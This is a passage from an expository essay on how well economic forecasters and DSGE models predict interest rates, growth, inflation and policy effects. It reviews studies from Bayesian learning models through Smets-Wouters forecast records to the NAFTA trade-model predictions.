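The tests check two assumptions at once, that forecasters use their information well and that they know the true model of the economy. *Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) keeps the first assumption and drops the second. Its forecasters are Bayesian, but they have to learn from the data how interest rates and growth behave. The theory of learning had long suggested that this might matter, and the paper added a measure of how long the learning takes.

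Their model of the interest rate on three-month American government debt has two parts, which forecasters cannot observe separately:

$$y_t = \mu_t + x_t, \qquad F_t\,y_{t+h} = \mu_t + \rho^h x_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the normal level of the interest rate, which moves in random steps and returns to an earlier value only by chance. The other part, $x_t$, is a temporary deviation, and a fraction $\rho$ of it remains after each quarter. A forecaster who sees the rate change has to decide how much of the change is permanent.

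In 1951, the forecasters in the model believe, on average, that $\rho$ is 0.76 and that permanent shocks account for 9 per cent of the variance of all shocks. Suppose the interest rate has been 6 per cent for years and drops to 5. A forecaster who is sure of those two numbers attributes about 0.3 points of the fall to a lower normal level, treats the other 0.7 as temporary, and forecasts 5.5 per cent for a year later. If the fall turns out to be permanent, her forecast is half a point too high. A quarter later the rate is still 5, so she lowers her one-year forecast to 5.4, which is also too high.

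She therefore fails the standard tests. Her forecasts are too high on average, her errors run in the same direction, and each time she revises a forecast down, the outcome is lower still. An economist looking back at her record would call her irrational, although she used all the data correctly given her beliefs about interest rates.

She learns only very slowly that falls in the rate tend to last. The rate's quarterly ups and downs look much the same whether its permanent part is small or fairly large. The difference shows up only in movements that take decades, and between 1951 and 2019 there was roughly one of those, a long rise until the early 1980s followed by a long fall. A lasting change could also mean either that temporary deviations fade more slowly than she thought or that permanent shocks are larger, and she can hardly tell which from the data.

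Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson gave such forecasters the actual interest rates from 1951 onwards and ran the standard tests on their forecasts. They did the same for growth, using a model in which the economy recovers from some recessions but permanently loses output in others. They compared the results with the Philadelphia survey and with the forecasts of the US Congressional Budget Office.

| Test | Actual forecasts | Bayesian forecasters in the model |
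|---|---|---|
| Interest rate a year ahead: average overestimate, in points | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Interest rate a quarter ahead: correlation of one error with the next | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Interest rate three quarters ahead: $\beta$ on revisions | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Growth one year ahead: rise in actual growth per point of forecast growth | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Growth four years ahead: the same | −0.42 | −0.38 |
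| Growth two years ahead: average overestimate, in points | 0.27 | 1.65 |

The interest rate forecasts cover 1981 to 2019, and the growth forecasts cover 1976 to 2019. A perfect forecaster would score 1 on the fourth and fifth tests. The Budget Office came close one year ahead, but its forecasts of faster growth four years ahead were followed by slower growth. After the recession of 2008–09, for example, it expected the economy to catch up quickly, but growth stayed modest. The Bayesian forecasters made the same mistake. The model does worst in the last row, where the Bayesian forecasters were far too optimistic about growth two years ahead and the Budget Office was not.

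Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson searched for the initial beliefs that best reproduced the anomalies, so they are open to the criticism that they chose beliefs to make the model fit. With enough freedom, this approach can rationalise a great deal. They defend the beliefs on historical grounds. Outside wartime, the United States had been on a gold or silver standard almost from its founding, and the yield on British perpetual bonds had never risen above 6 per cent between 1727 and 1951. A sensible person in 1951 would therefore have expected interest rates to return to normal. The three-month rate then climbed to about 15 per cent in 1981 and was near zero by 2009.

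Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson also simulated 500 histories of an interest rate whose true behaviour they had set. Simulated forecasters who started out believing that changes in the rate were less persistent than they really were failed the tests in the same way as real forecasters. Those who started out believing that changes were more persistent failed in the opposite direction, and the anomalies mostly disappeared when beliefs were centred on the truth. After almost seventy years of data, the forecasters who had started with the wrong beliefs were still well short of the truth. If the true behaviour of the rate also changed now and then, the three economists think that learning could go on for centuries.

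Lucas and Prescott expected people to correct persistent errors, but the forecasters in the model cannot do so by looking at their past record, because their forecasts already take it into account. Correcting the errors would also have gained them little, since forecasters who began with much vaguer beliefs in 1951 would have made errors only about 3 per cent smaller than those in the Philadelphia survey.

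### Forecasts up to eleven years ahead

The Philadelphia survey mostly asks about the next year or so, though since 2005 it has also provided individual forecasts of inflation between five and ten years ahead. *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?* (Crump, Eusepi and colleagues, 2025) uses individual forecasts of 16 variables from the Blue Chip Economic Indicators, which collects long-range forecasts twice a year from about fifty banks, manufacturers and consulting firms. The data run from 1998 to 2016, and the forecasts start with the current year and extend seven to eleven years ahead.

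The forecasters' ranking by optimism about the near future was only weakly related to their ranking for the distant future, whereas their rankings for six years ahead and for seven to eleven years ahead were nearly the same. The distinction between a normal level and a temporary deviation explains this pattern. Suppose one forecaster thinks that normal growth is 2 per cent and that the economy is in a boom, while another thinks that normal growth is 2.5 per cent and that the economy is in a slump. The first will forecast higher growth for next year and lower growth for the next decade. Once the boom and the slump have faded, their forecasts differ only because of their views of normal growth, so their ranking no longer changes.

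The typical forecaster's long-run growth forecast also varied over time, by about a tenth of its average. If that average is 2.5 per cent, the variation is a quarter of a percentage point, which over fifty years changes the level of income by about 13 per cent. In the usual DSGE model, by contrast, everyone knows the long-run growth rate, so nobody has a reason to revise it or disagree about it.

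Crump and colleagues criticise the regression of errors on revisions but make no claim about whether the forecasters were rational. Their objection is that forecasters revise their long-run view of one variable when their short-run view of others changes. The study found significant evidence of such links for 10 of the 16 variables. A test that uses inflation alone can therefore make a reaction to news about unemployment or interest rates look like a bias. The same criticism applies to Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, whose forecasters learn about interest rates only from past interest rates.

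### Bad reasoning or too little data

The surveys show that people do not have rational expectations with full information, even though the forecasters surveyed are among the best-informed people in the economy. It is much harder to tell from a survey whether they reason badly or reason well from too little data. Bordalo and colleagues found the strongest overreaction in series whose movements fade quickly, which counts against the learning explanation because a Bayesian should learn about such series quickly. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson accept that overreaction could be added to their model, and the truth is probably a mixture of overreaction and learning. Learning seems the better explanation for slow-moving things like the normal interest rate or average growth, which matter most over long horizons.

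If people's errors come from learning, a model's forecast for 2075 is harder to trust than if they come from a fixed bias. An economist could measure a fixed bias and put it in the model. But errors that depend on how far people's starting beliefs were from the truth can change direction after the next break, so past surveys are a poor guide to them. The economist also has to estimate the average growth rate from the same seventy years of data, yet she assumes that everyone in her model knows it.

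### Whether people act on their answers

Professional forecasters have little at stake in their survey answers and may not report exactly what they believe. For example, in a contest that rewards only the most accurate forecaster, a forecaster can improve her chance of winning by standing out from the crowd. Forecasters also don't set most prices or do most of the saving. Kumar, Afrouzi and colleagues (2015) surveyed managers in New Zealand, where the central bank had had an inflation target for 25 years. Managers who expected high inflation soon also tended to expect it later, although the vast majority believed that the bank could control inflation. Professional forecasters' long-run expectations are therefore weak evidence of what firms expect.

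The best evidence that beliefs affect behaviour comes from experiments that change people's beliefs. Roth and Wohlfart (2020) showed different members of an American online panel different professional forecasts of the chance of a recession. People updated their view of the economy, then of their own prospects, and adjusted their spending plans and share purchases.

Bond prices offer indirect support. When long-term interest rates are unusually far above short-term ones, textbook theory predicts that long-term rates will rise, but they have tended to fall. If bond traders hold the same beliefs as Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson's forecasters, the theory fits the data, because traders keep finding that the normal rate is lower than they thought. Many economists instead explain the pattern by changes in the reward investors require for risk, and it is impossible to tell from prices alone which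 explanation is right.

Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, replaced the rational expectations of income and interest rates in standard models of household spending with average expectations from surveys. Spending in these models then responded to shocks as sluggishly as it does in the data, provided that households differed from one another. With a single representative household, the response was too weak. This suggests that models can assume optimising behaviour without assuming rational expectations, at least for spending over a few years. But the expectations came from professional forecasters, and Cai had to extrapolate them into the distant future, which the surveys do not cover.

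## Forecast records up to three years ahead

Friedman would have judged a model by its predictions, even if its households were assumed to know more than the people who answer surveys. Economists can check the predictions of DSGE models over short horizons, because central banks use them to forecast growth and inflation up to about three years ahead, and the outcomes are soon known.

Economists judge a model's forecasts against benchmarks. The simplest are a constant, such as average growth, and the random-walk forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the latest one. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each series from recent values of all the series, with no theory of why they move together. A VAR that uses the last four quarters of seven series has 203 coefficients, and with only a couple of hundred quarters of data, many of them will fit noise. Forecasters therefore often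 use a Bayesian VAR, which starts from a simple guess about each coefficient and adjusts it only as far as the data justify. Economists usually compare methods by their root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of the errors and gives extra weight to large ones.

### How DSGE models came to compete

Early DSGE models were too simple for forecasting. Smets and Wouters (2007) argued in *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* that a larger one could compete with statistical models. In their model, households and firms optimise and have rational expectations, but prices and wages adjust slowly, and seven kinds of random shock hit the economy. Smets and Wouters estimated most of the parameters from American data on output, consumption, investment, wages, hours worked, inflation and the interest rate.

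They then forecast the years 1990 to 2004. One quarter ahead, the DSGE model improved on a simple VAR by 6 per cent for output and 2 per cent for inflation. Three years ahead, it improved by 32 per cent for output and 74 per cent for inflation. At that horizon, the Bayesian VAR was 38 per cent better than the simple VAR for inflation but 16 per cent worse for output.

The advantage grows with the horizon, as one would hope from a model based partly on economic theory, but fifteen years contain only five separate three-year spans, all in a calm period. The test was also easier than it looks. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, point out that modellers chose the features of the Smets-Wouters model to fit data up to about 2004. A true out-of-sample test could therefore begin only after that, even if economists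 estimate the parameters using only earlier data.

Gürkaynak and his co-authors tested the same model against a wider range of alternatives, using forecasts made from 1992 onward, up to two years ahead, and outcomes up to 2007. No method was best for every variable and horizon. For output growth, a simple autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past alone, tended to be best one quarter ahead, and the DSGE model two years ahead. For inflation, the DSGE model tended to be best one quarter ahead and the autoregression two years ahead. The large Bayesian VAR that Smets and Wouters had used for comparison was less accurate than a VAR with only three series. Every coefficient that a forecaster estimates from a short sample adds some error. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) gives this as one reason why its agent-based model, which has no estimated parameters,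 does about as well as far larger ones.

The DSGE model's inflation forecasts also got worse relative to the simple methods towards the end of the sample, after Smets and Wouters had settled on its design. Gürkaynak and colleagues suggest that this is because the model was by then forecasting data that Smets and Wouters could not have used to design it. But the period is short, and the model's growth forecasts improved relative to the autoregression over the same years.

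### The best of a poor field

*How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010) examines both whether the Smets-Wouters model forecasts better than its rivals and whether it forecasts well, since a model can do the first without the second. Statistical agencies revise their figures for years, so Edge and Gürkaynak rebuilt the data as they stood on each of 104 dates between 1992 and 2004 when Federal Reserve staff prepared a forecast. They re-estimated the model on every date and forecast up to eight quarters ahead, counting the current quarter as the first.

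The DSGE model had smaller typical errors than the Bayesian VAR and the Fed's staff, except for inflation at very short horizons. Then Edge and Gürkaynak ran the regression

$$x_t = \alpha + \beta\,\hat{x}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the forecast and $x_t$ the outcome. A good forecast has $\alpha$ near 0 and $\beta$ near 1, and explains much of the variation in the outcome. For the DSGE model's inflation forecasts four quarters ahead, $\beta$ was 0.21 and the forecasts explained 2 per cent of the variation. When the model forecast inflation one point higher than usual, actual inflation was only about 0.2 points higher. For output growth, $\beta$ was 0.51 and the forecasts explained 8 per cent. The Fed's staff and the Bayesian VAR did no better. A constant equal to the average over the whole period did about as well as any of them.

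Christopher Sims, who introduced VARs to macroeconomics, objected in a published comment that nobody could have used that constant, because they would have needed to know the average in advance. Among the methods available at the time, the DSGE model forecast both growth and inflation significantly better than the Bayesian VAR and the random walk. Sims added that a poor forecast is one that some feasible method could have beaten, and he thought the Bayesian VAR would have forecast better with more careful settings.

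The same disagreement arose over forecast ranges. The DSGE model's typical error for inflation six quarters ahead was about 0.9 points at an annual rate, so a 95 per cent range around a forecast of 2 per cent would run from about 0.2 to 3.8. Edge and Gürkaynak thought this range too wide to be much use. Sims replied that policymakers should want to know how uncertain the future is, and that Sweden's central bank published even wider ranges. He seems right, but only if the ranges are well calibrated. Sims regretted that Edge and Gürkaynak had not counted how often outcomes fell inside the ranges the model itself implied.

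### Does good policy leave nothing to predict?

Edge and Gürkaynak defended the model despite its poor forecasts. If inflation is heading for 3 per cent next year and the central bank wants 2, a competent bank will raise interest rates enough to remove the extra point, leaving only surprises. Someone who understood the economy perfectly would then forecast 2 per cent every year and explain none of the variation in inflation. Strong monetary policy after the mid-1980s may have had this effect. But Edge and Gürkaynak conceded that a wrong model, in which inflation just fluctuates at random around a constant, also implies that the variation can't be forecast, so forecasts from calm years can't separate good models from bad ones.

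This is a fair point about calm years, but it doesn't fit the model's forecasts. If the model had implied that inflation was unpredictable, its forecasts would hardly have moved. The economist David Romer pointed out in the discussion of the paper that they moved a good deal, and the regression shows that these movements had little to do with actual inflation. The defence is also weaker for growth. In the Smets-Wouters model, a central bank cannot stabilise prices, wages and output all at once, so some movements in output should remain predictable.

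Sims had a better argument, which starts from the fact that interest rates did move predictably. The DSGE model explained 17 to 20 per cent of the variation in interest rate changes four and five quarters ahead. In the model, interest rates strongly affect growth and inflation. If it had got those effects badly wrong, predictable changes in interest rates would have led it to forecast swings in growth and inflation that never came. This evidence is indirect, because a fixed forecast of 2 per cent inflation would also have avoided false swings without any account of interest rates.

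The financial crisis was a harder test. Edge and Gürkaynak extended their comparison to 2010, using the Blue Chip survey of private forecasters in place of the Fed staff's forecasts. A year ahead, the DSGE model and the private forecasters were about equally wrong. Both failed to predict the recession and then underestimated its depth. The private forecasters corrected their forecasts as each quarter approached, because they followed monthly figures and the news. The DSGE model had no financial sector, and it forecast interest rates far below zero. Ricardo Reis, another commentator, argued that if good policy explained the earlier record, such large and persistent errors would have been very unlikely unless policy had suddenly stopped working. He thought larger shocks had exposed faults the model always had.

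### The inflation of 2021

The next large surprise was a surge in American inflation. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) reports that econometric models, machine learning, surveys of professionals and central banks' projections all predicted moderate inflation for the year ahead, but it averaged almost 7 per cent. Forecasters had few comparable episodes to learn from, because nearly four decades of stable inflation separated the surge from the oil shocks of the 1970s. The paper estimates that inflation would have peaked about 2.5 percentage points lower without the demand shocks of the last three quarters of 2021. The government had planned its large spending package of March 2021 on the assumption that inflation would stay low, so the forecasts may have helped cause the surge.

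Central banks' projections combine several models with staff judgement, so this miss doesn't show how a DSGE model would have done alone. Methods without rational agents failed too, which makes it hard to blame rational expectations in particular. Refining a statistical method often gains little. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) tried several variations on its main benchmark models and found that any improvements were small and inconsistent. The best benchmark overall was a plain average of the forecasts from an autoregression, a Bayesian VAR and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It did about as well as the paper's own method, which is based on the IMF's forecasts.

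### Professional forecasters and recessions

If experts who use their own judgement predict downturns much better than DSGE models, the models are missing something that people know. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, studied 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, counting any year in which output fell. They used the average of private forecasters, collected by the firm Consensus Economics, and the IMF's own forecasts. All of these are judgements by economists, who may consult models, and none is the output of a rational-agent model. The private forecasts look like this:

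| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms | Average overestimate of growth in recession years, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 |

The IMF's record was almost the same. The data cover 1,306 country-years. The private forecasters were right the April before about whether output would fall in 1,150 of those cases. Someone who always predicted that it would not fall would have been right in 1,153.

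That comparison is a little unfair. A forecaster who sees a 30 per cent chance of a 3 per cent fall in output and a 70 per cent chance of 3 per cent growth should forecast growth of 1.2 per cent. Good forecasters will therefore rarely predict a recession more than a year ahead. It is more telling that forecasters cut their forecasts repeatedly, a little at a time, much as average inflation forecasts in the surveys underreacted to news. They were also too slow to recognise booms. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts for that year were about 1.5 points too low.

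An and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including late data, the fear of looking foolish and models that cannot produce large swings away from normal. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference. The failure to predict recessions a year ahead is not unique to DSGE models, and judgemental forecasts beat them mainly in the last few months.

### Swapping the data

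In *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022), the statisticians McDonald and Shalizi examined whether the Smets-Wouters model would perform worse with the wrong data. They estimated it on 200 quarters of American data and tested its forecasts on the next 51, from 2006 to 2018. Then they re-estimated it with its seven data series in each of the 5,039 possible wrong orders, so that it might receive hours worked in place of investment.

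| How the versions are compared | Swaps that beat the correct order |
|---|---|
| Squared forecast error, as an average percentage change across the seven series | 38% |
| Squared forecast error, relative to how much each series varies | 51% |
| Probability that the estimated model gave to the later data | 8% |
| Fit to the first 200 quarters, allowing for prior beliefs about the parameters | 0% |

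If it made no difference which data series the model used for which variable, the correct order would be equally likely to rank anywhere. It ranked near the middle by squared error. It ranked much higher when judged by probabilities, but about 400 wrong orders still beat it. In the best of these, the model treated output as inflation, inflation as consumption, consumption as wages and wages as output, so its households benefited from inflation.

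Defenders of the model can point to the bottom row, which McDonald and Shalizi emphasize less. The model fitted the earlier data better with the variables in their correct order than with any of the swaps, so its fit does distinguish the real economy from a scrambled one. Hours worked also tended to stay in its proper place in the versions that forecast best. But the correct order ranked only near the middle on new data, which is what one would expect if economists had shaped the model around the earlier data.

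The test period also matters because it includes the financial crisis. Ten years after the crisis, the correctly ordered model was still forecasting a stronger recovery than occurred. Hendry and Mizon expect a model with a built-in equilibrium to fail this way after a break. Some of the swapped versions may have forecast better only because they were not pulled towards the old growth rate. If so, the result has as much to do with the break as with the model's account of households and firms.

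In their other test, McDonald and Shalizi removed breaks by simulating data from the model itself, so its equations were exactly right and its parameters never changed. They then estimated the model on between 25 and 275 years of those data. They repeated this a hundred times and started each search at the true parameter values, which should have made estimation easy.

The forecasts improved only until the model had about a century of data, when their errors were slightly larger than those of forecasts made with the true parameters. Many of the parameter estimates remained inaccurate. The estimate of the parameter that governs how hours worked respond to wages was about 93 per cent too low, and the data contained almost no information about how closely wages follow past inflation. McDonald and Shalizi estimate that getting reliable parameter values would take thousands of years of data from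 an economy that did not change.

They describe the forecasts in this experiment as dismal, which seems too harsh, since forecasts made with the true parameters were only slightly better. They also write that VARs forecast much better than DSGE models, but they cite Edge and Gürkaynak, who found the opposite for their Bayesian VAR. The failure to recover the parameters is still serious, because two sets of parameters can give nearly the same forecasts but very different answers about how a tax cut affects hours worked.

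McDonald and Shalizi take no side on whether models should assume rational agents. They note that the proposed alternatives may, for all anyone knows, have the same statistical flaws, and they invite supporters and opponents of those alternatives to run the same checks. They tested only one modern DSGE model, although it is the standard one. They also tested an older model, which gave similar results.

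### Forecasts and "what if" questions

The other common defence of DSGE models is that they are meant to answer questions such as what would happen if the central bank raised interest rates, and that forecasting is secondary. McDonald and Shalizi reply that a model with the right causes in it should forecast well too. That is only partly true, because a model can be useful for policy advice and still forecast poorly when unforeseeable shocks cause most of the variation in growth. Suppose that policy changes typically move growth by 0.3 points and unforeseeable shocks move it by 2. A model that was exactly right about policy, and knew every policy change in advance, would explain about 2 per cent of the variation in growth ($0.3^2/(0.3^2+2^2) \approx 0.02$).

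So the defence can explain why a good model might barely beat a constant. It has more trouble explaining why the model lost to versions of itself with the labels scrambled, because a correct model should forecast at least as well as any other that uses the same data, apart from estimation error and structural breaks. The defence also doesn't help with the parameters, which matter more for "what if" questions than for forecasts. In the simulations, the estimate of how slowly wages adjust was correlated (0.43) with the estimate of how slowly the central bank changes interest rates. Errors in the two estimates therefore tend to occur together, although DSGE models were supposed to separate workers' behaviour from the central bank's.

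*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) tests the defence in a simulated economy. Far from normal conditions, a DSGE model simplified to straight-line relations, as the Smets-Wouters model is, had an error of about 0.80, against 0.37 for a plain neural network. When policy changed, the network's error was 1.18, because its training data came from a narrow range of conditions. After training on DSGE simulations of a wider range, its error fell to 0.06. Real data cannot contain a policy that nobody has tried, so a model that can simulate one is valuable. But the simulated economy was a DSGE model too, and the simulations helped because they came from the correct model of it.

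As an example, Reis considered the Federal Reserve's sharp interest rate cuts after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Using the Smets-Wouters model, he estimated that if the Fed had kept to its earlier course, quarterly inflation in the spring of 2003 would have been close to zero instead of 0.3 per cent. No forecast record can confirm that figure, because nobody can observe what would have happened, although Reis accepted that poor forecasts were a strong hint against trusting it. He wanted economists to compare the models' predicted responses with natural experiments, in which policy changes for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy.

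## Predictions of policy changes checked against outcomes

The best reason to use rational-agent models in a changing world is the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the statistical models governments used to choose policies were unreliable for this purpose, because people change their behavior when policy changes.

The couple aged 45 spread their lifetime income evenly over forty years. Suppose that for decades the government has occasionally sent every household an unexpected rebate of 1,000, and each time households like theirs have spent 25 more a year. An economist comparing the rebates with spending would conclude that people spend 2.5 per cent of any extra income in the year they get it. If the government then cut taxes by 1,000 a year for good, the economist would forecast that the couple would spend 25 more a year. But the couple would gain 20,000 over their twenty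 remaining working years, so they would spend 500 more a year (ignoring how the government pays for the cut).

The couple's wish to spend evenly and the number of years they have left did not change. A model built on those two facts correctly predicts how they respond to both the rebate and the tax cut. Lucas concluded that economists should look for "deep" parameters, which describe preferences and technology and don't change when policy does.

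Hardly anyone disputes that people's responses depend on what they expect a policy to be, but it is more doubtful that a modeller can work out the new response by assuming that people understand the new policy. If half of all households think the next government will reverse the tax cut within a year, average spending rises by about 260. An economist could not have predicted that from households' preferences alone, even knowing them perfectly.

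### Do the deep parameters stay fixed?

American monetary policy changed sharply in 1979, when the Federal Reserve set out to end high inflation. If forward-looking models have deep parameters, meaning ones that don't depend on policy, those parameters should have stayed the same through the change. The parameters of backward-looking models, which relate spending and inflation only to their past values, should have shifted. Arturo Estrella and Jeff Fuhrer tested this in 1999 and found that some forward-looking models were less stable than the backward-looking ones, which also fitted the data better.

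This counts against those particular models, not against Lucas's argument, which is a point of logic. But it also means that deriving an equation from optimising agents does not guarantee that its parameters will stay the same when policy changes, so researchers have to test whether they do.

In 2007, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez estimated a DSGE model whose parameters could drift over time, and found that the parameters describing price-setting moved together with inflation. Many DSGE models assume that a fixed share of firms can change their prices each quarter. If the share is 25 per cent, a price lasts four quarters on average. But when inflation is 10 per cent, a firm that waits a year falls 10 per cent behind everyone else's prices, so it will want to change its price more often. Firms therefore choose the share partly in response to the central bank, so by Lucas's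 standard it is no more a deep parameter, one that stays the same when policy changes, than the 2.5 per cent in the rebate example.

Modellers can correct this by modelling the firm's decision to change its price. But whatever they then treat as constant, such as the cost of changing a price, may also change, and over fifty years even people's patience or taste for work could change.

The forecasting failures of the 1970s helped persuade economists to adopt rational expectations. Hendry and Mizon, in *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling*, think this was partly a misdiagnosis, because forecasts fail systematically mainly when averages shift. Suppose instead that a policy change leaves average inflation at 2 per cent but makes inflation more persistent, so that a tenth of any gap from 2 closes each year, where half did before. After a year of 4 per cent inflation, an economist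 using the old equation forecasts 3 per cent, but inflation is 3.8. After a year of zero inflation, she forecasts 1 per cent, but inflation is 0.2. Her forecast is 0.8 points too low in the first case and 0.8 too high in the second, so her average error is zero.

Her policy advice suffers much more. She predicts that 0.125 points of a one-point rise in inflation will remain after three years, when the true figure is 0.73. The Lucas critique can therefore matter a great deal for "what if" questions while having little visible effect on forecast accuracy. Hendry and Mizon recommend choosing forecasting models and policy models separately, then combining their results. If a simple, robust rule forecasts inflation of 3 per cent, and a policy model implies that a rise in interest rates lowers inflation by 0.4 points, they would forecast 2.6 per cent.

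### Commuters, retiring workers and Mexican schoolchildren

Daniel McFadden made one of the best-known successful predictions with a model of people who choose the option they like best. Before San Francisco's BART rail system opened, McFadden's team asked commuters how they travelled to work, and estimated from their answers how much they disliked spending time and money on the journey. A trip by car, bus or train then gets a score $V$ that depends on its time and cost, and the share of commuters who choose option $i$ is

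$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

If the car scores 0 and the bus −1, 73 per cent of commuters drive and 27 per cent take the bus. If a train that scores −1.5 is added, the formula predicts that 14 per cent will take it, although nobody in the data has ever done so. This illustrates Lucas's idea, since the new option changes people's choices but not their tastes. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of commuters. McFadden forecast less than half that, and the actual share was very close to his forecast. He later said that some of the accuracy was luck, given the forecast's margin of error.

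Commuters make this choice every working day and soon learn how long the train takes, so predicting it required assuming consistent preferences but almost nothing about expectations. Retirement is a harder test. Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise studied a large American firm that offered some employees a bonus for retiring in one particular year. They estimated three models from data on earlier retirements and used each to predict how many people would take the offer.

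One of the three models was a purely statistical equation. The other two assumed that workers look ahead, but one assumed that they calculate more. Suppose that retiring today is worth 100 to a worker and retiring next year is worth 95. Working beyond that will be worth either 115 or 75, with equal odds, and she will find out which by next year. A worker who compares fixed plans values them at 100, 95 and an average of 95, so she retires today. A worker who solves the whole problem realises that she can wait until next year and then pick the better option. That gives her either 115 or 95, an average of 105, so she keeps working.

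Both forward-looking models predicted the response to the offer much better than the statistical equation did, but the fully rational model did no better than the simpler one. Workers evidently thought about their future pensions, but there was no sign that they made the more elaborate calculation the fully rational model assumes.

Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin published an even cleaner test in 2006, using Mexico's school subsidies. In the late 1990s the government began paying poor rural families whose children attended school, starting with randomly chosen villages. Todd and Wolpin estimated a model of parents' decisions without data on families who had received the money, predicted the subsidies' effect, and compared the prediction with the experiment's results.

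Todd and Wolpin could predict the effect of a school subsidy from data on families without one, because a subsidy gives a family the same choice that some unsubsidized families already face. Suppose parents earn 1,000 and their child could earn 300. With a subsidy of 100 for attending school, the family has 1,100 if the child goes to school and 1,300 if the child works. An unsubsidized family faces the same choice if the parents earn 1,100 and the child could earn 200, and the data included families with many different incomes and child wages. The predictions broadly matched the experiment. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to find a payment schedule that would keep children in school longer at a similar cost, which they could not have found from the experiment alone.

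In each of these cases, the new policy was a new combination of things people had already experienced, such as travel times, pension payments and wages. Most of them also faced their choice within a few years, in an economy that was otherwise much the same.

### Savers who do nothing

Retirement saving is a good test of these models because it is the textbook example of planning ahead. In 2014 Raj Chetty and co-authors used 41 million observations of people's savings in Denmark to study how they responded to changes in tax subsidies for pension accounts. About 15 per cent of people responded, mostly by moving money from other accounts into the subsidised ones. For each dollar the government spent on subsidies, total saving rose by about one cent.

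The small response of total saving can be rational, because people whose savings earn more can afford to save less, which may offset the incentive to save more. The response to automatic contributions is harder to reconcile with the model. If an employer puts 1,000 of a worker's pay into a pension, a worker who already saves as much as she wants should save 1,000 less elsewhere. Most Danish workers did not, so their total savings rose substantially.

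This weakens the prediction, which looked safe at the start, that the couple would save more after learning that their pension will be smaller. People might respond to a pension cut, since it is bigger news than a change in a tax subsidy. But a government that relied on the rational-agent prediction and waited for people to adjust would be taking a risk that automatic contributions largely avoid.

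### Spain and NAFTA

Governments usually assess trade agreements with applied general equilibrium models. *Quantitative Trade Models* (Kehoe, Pujolàs and Rossbach, 2016) explains that in these models one household in each country chooses the goods it likes best within its income, and prices adjust until supply equals demand in every industry. Modellers set the parameters so that the model reproduces a chosen base year exactly. Most of these models are static, so nobody in them forecasts anything. Comparing their predictions with outcomes therefore tests the assumption that people optimise, but not the assumption that they have rational expectations.

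Kehoe and two colleagues modeled the tax reform that accompanied Spain's entry to the European Community in 1986. Their model predicted much of the change in relative prices and in the sizes of industries over the next two years, especially once they included the other large shocks of that time.

Predictions for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which joined the United States, Canada and Mexico in 1994, were much worse. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, found that three of the most prominent models had drastically underestimated its effect on trade. In *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, Kehoe later compared the predictions of Horacio Sobarzo's model with the actual change in Mexico's imports from its two partners, relative to Mexican GDP, between 1989 and 2009. The results for five of the 21 industries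 follow as examples.

| Industry | Actual growth of imports, per cent | Sobarzo's prediction | Prediction from little-traded products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 218.5 | −2.7 | 115.9 |
| Food | 128.8 | −5.0 | 94.7 |
| Metal products | 94.8 | 9.5 | 90.9 |
| Transport equipment | 97.7 | 11.2 | 56.7 |
| Wood | 2.9 | 11.7 | 65.6 |

The model predicted that imports would fall in nine industries, but they fell only in petroleum. Across all 21 industries, the correlation between prediction and outcome was −0.12, so using the model to pick the industries whose imports would grow most would have worked slightly worse than guessing.

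The last column comes from a rule without any economic theory, which predicts that imports will grow most in industries where many products were hardly traded before. Its correlation with the outcome was 0.47. That rule works because of a pattern that the models could not reproduce. They treat each country's version of a product as different and combine them like this:

$$y = \Big(\sum_i a_i\, y_i^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

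Here $y_i$ is the amount bought from country $i$, and $a_i$ is a weight that the modeller sets to match existing trade. The number $\rho$ determines how readily buyers switch between countries. With a typical value, a 10 per cent fall in the relative price of Canadian goods might raise purchases of them by 23 per cent relative to other countries' goods. The percentage is the same whether Mexico buys a lot from Canada or almost nothing. If it buys nothing, $a_i$ is zero, and the model predicts that Mexico will buy nothing from Canada at any price. In reality, trade agreements lead firms to start exporting products they barely sold abroad before. Of the 1,855 products Canada exported to Mexico, 1,326 together made up a tenth of the trade.

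The NAFTA models were wrong about which products firms would sell abroad. This doesn't show that Mexican households failed to act rationally, and an economist could correct the error while still assuming rational agents. Kehoe and colleagues favour this because they see no realistic alternative for this kind of question. They also point out that the models performed similarly despite their different assumptions. A government that consulted several of them and was reassured by their agreement would have been no better off than one that consulted a single model.

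### Separating a policy from everything else

Mexico also had a currency crisis in 1994–95, and China became a major exporter before 2009. Comparing the predicted and actual changes in trade counts the effects of both events as errors in the model. Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2024), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, argue that such comparisons mix the question of whether a model is right about the effect of the policy with the question of whether it can forecast everything else that happens at the same time. Policymakers usually need to know only whether it is right about the effect of the policy.

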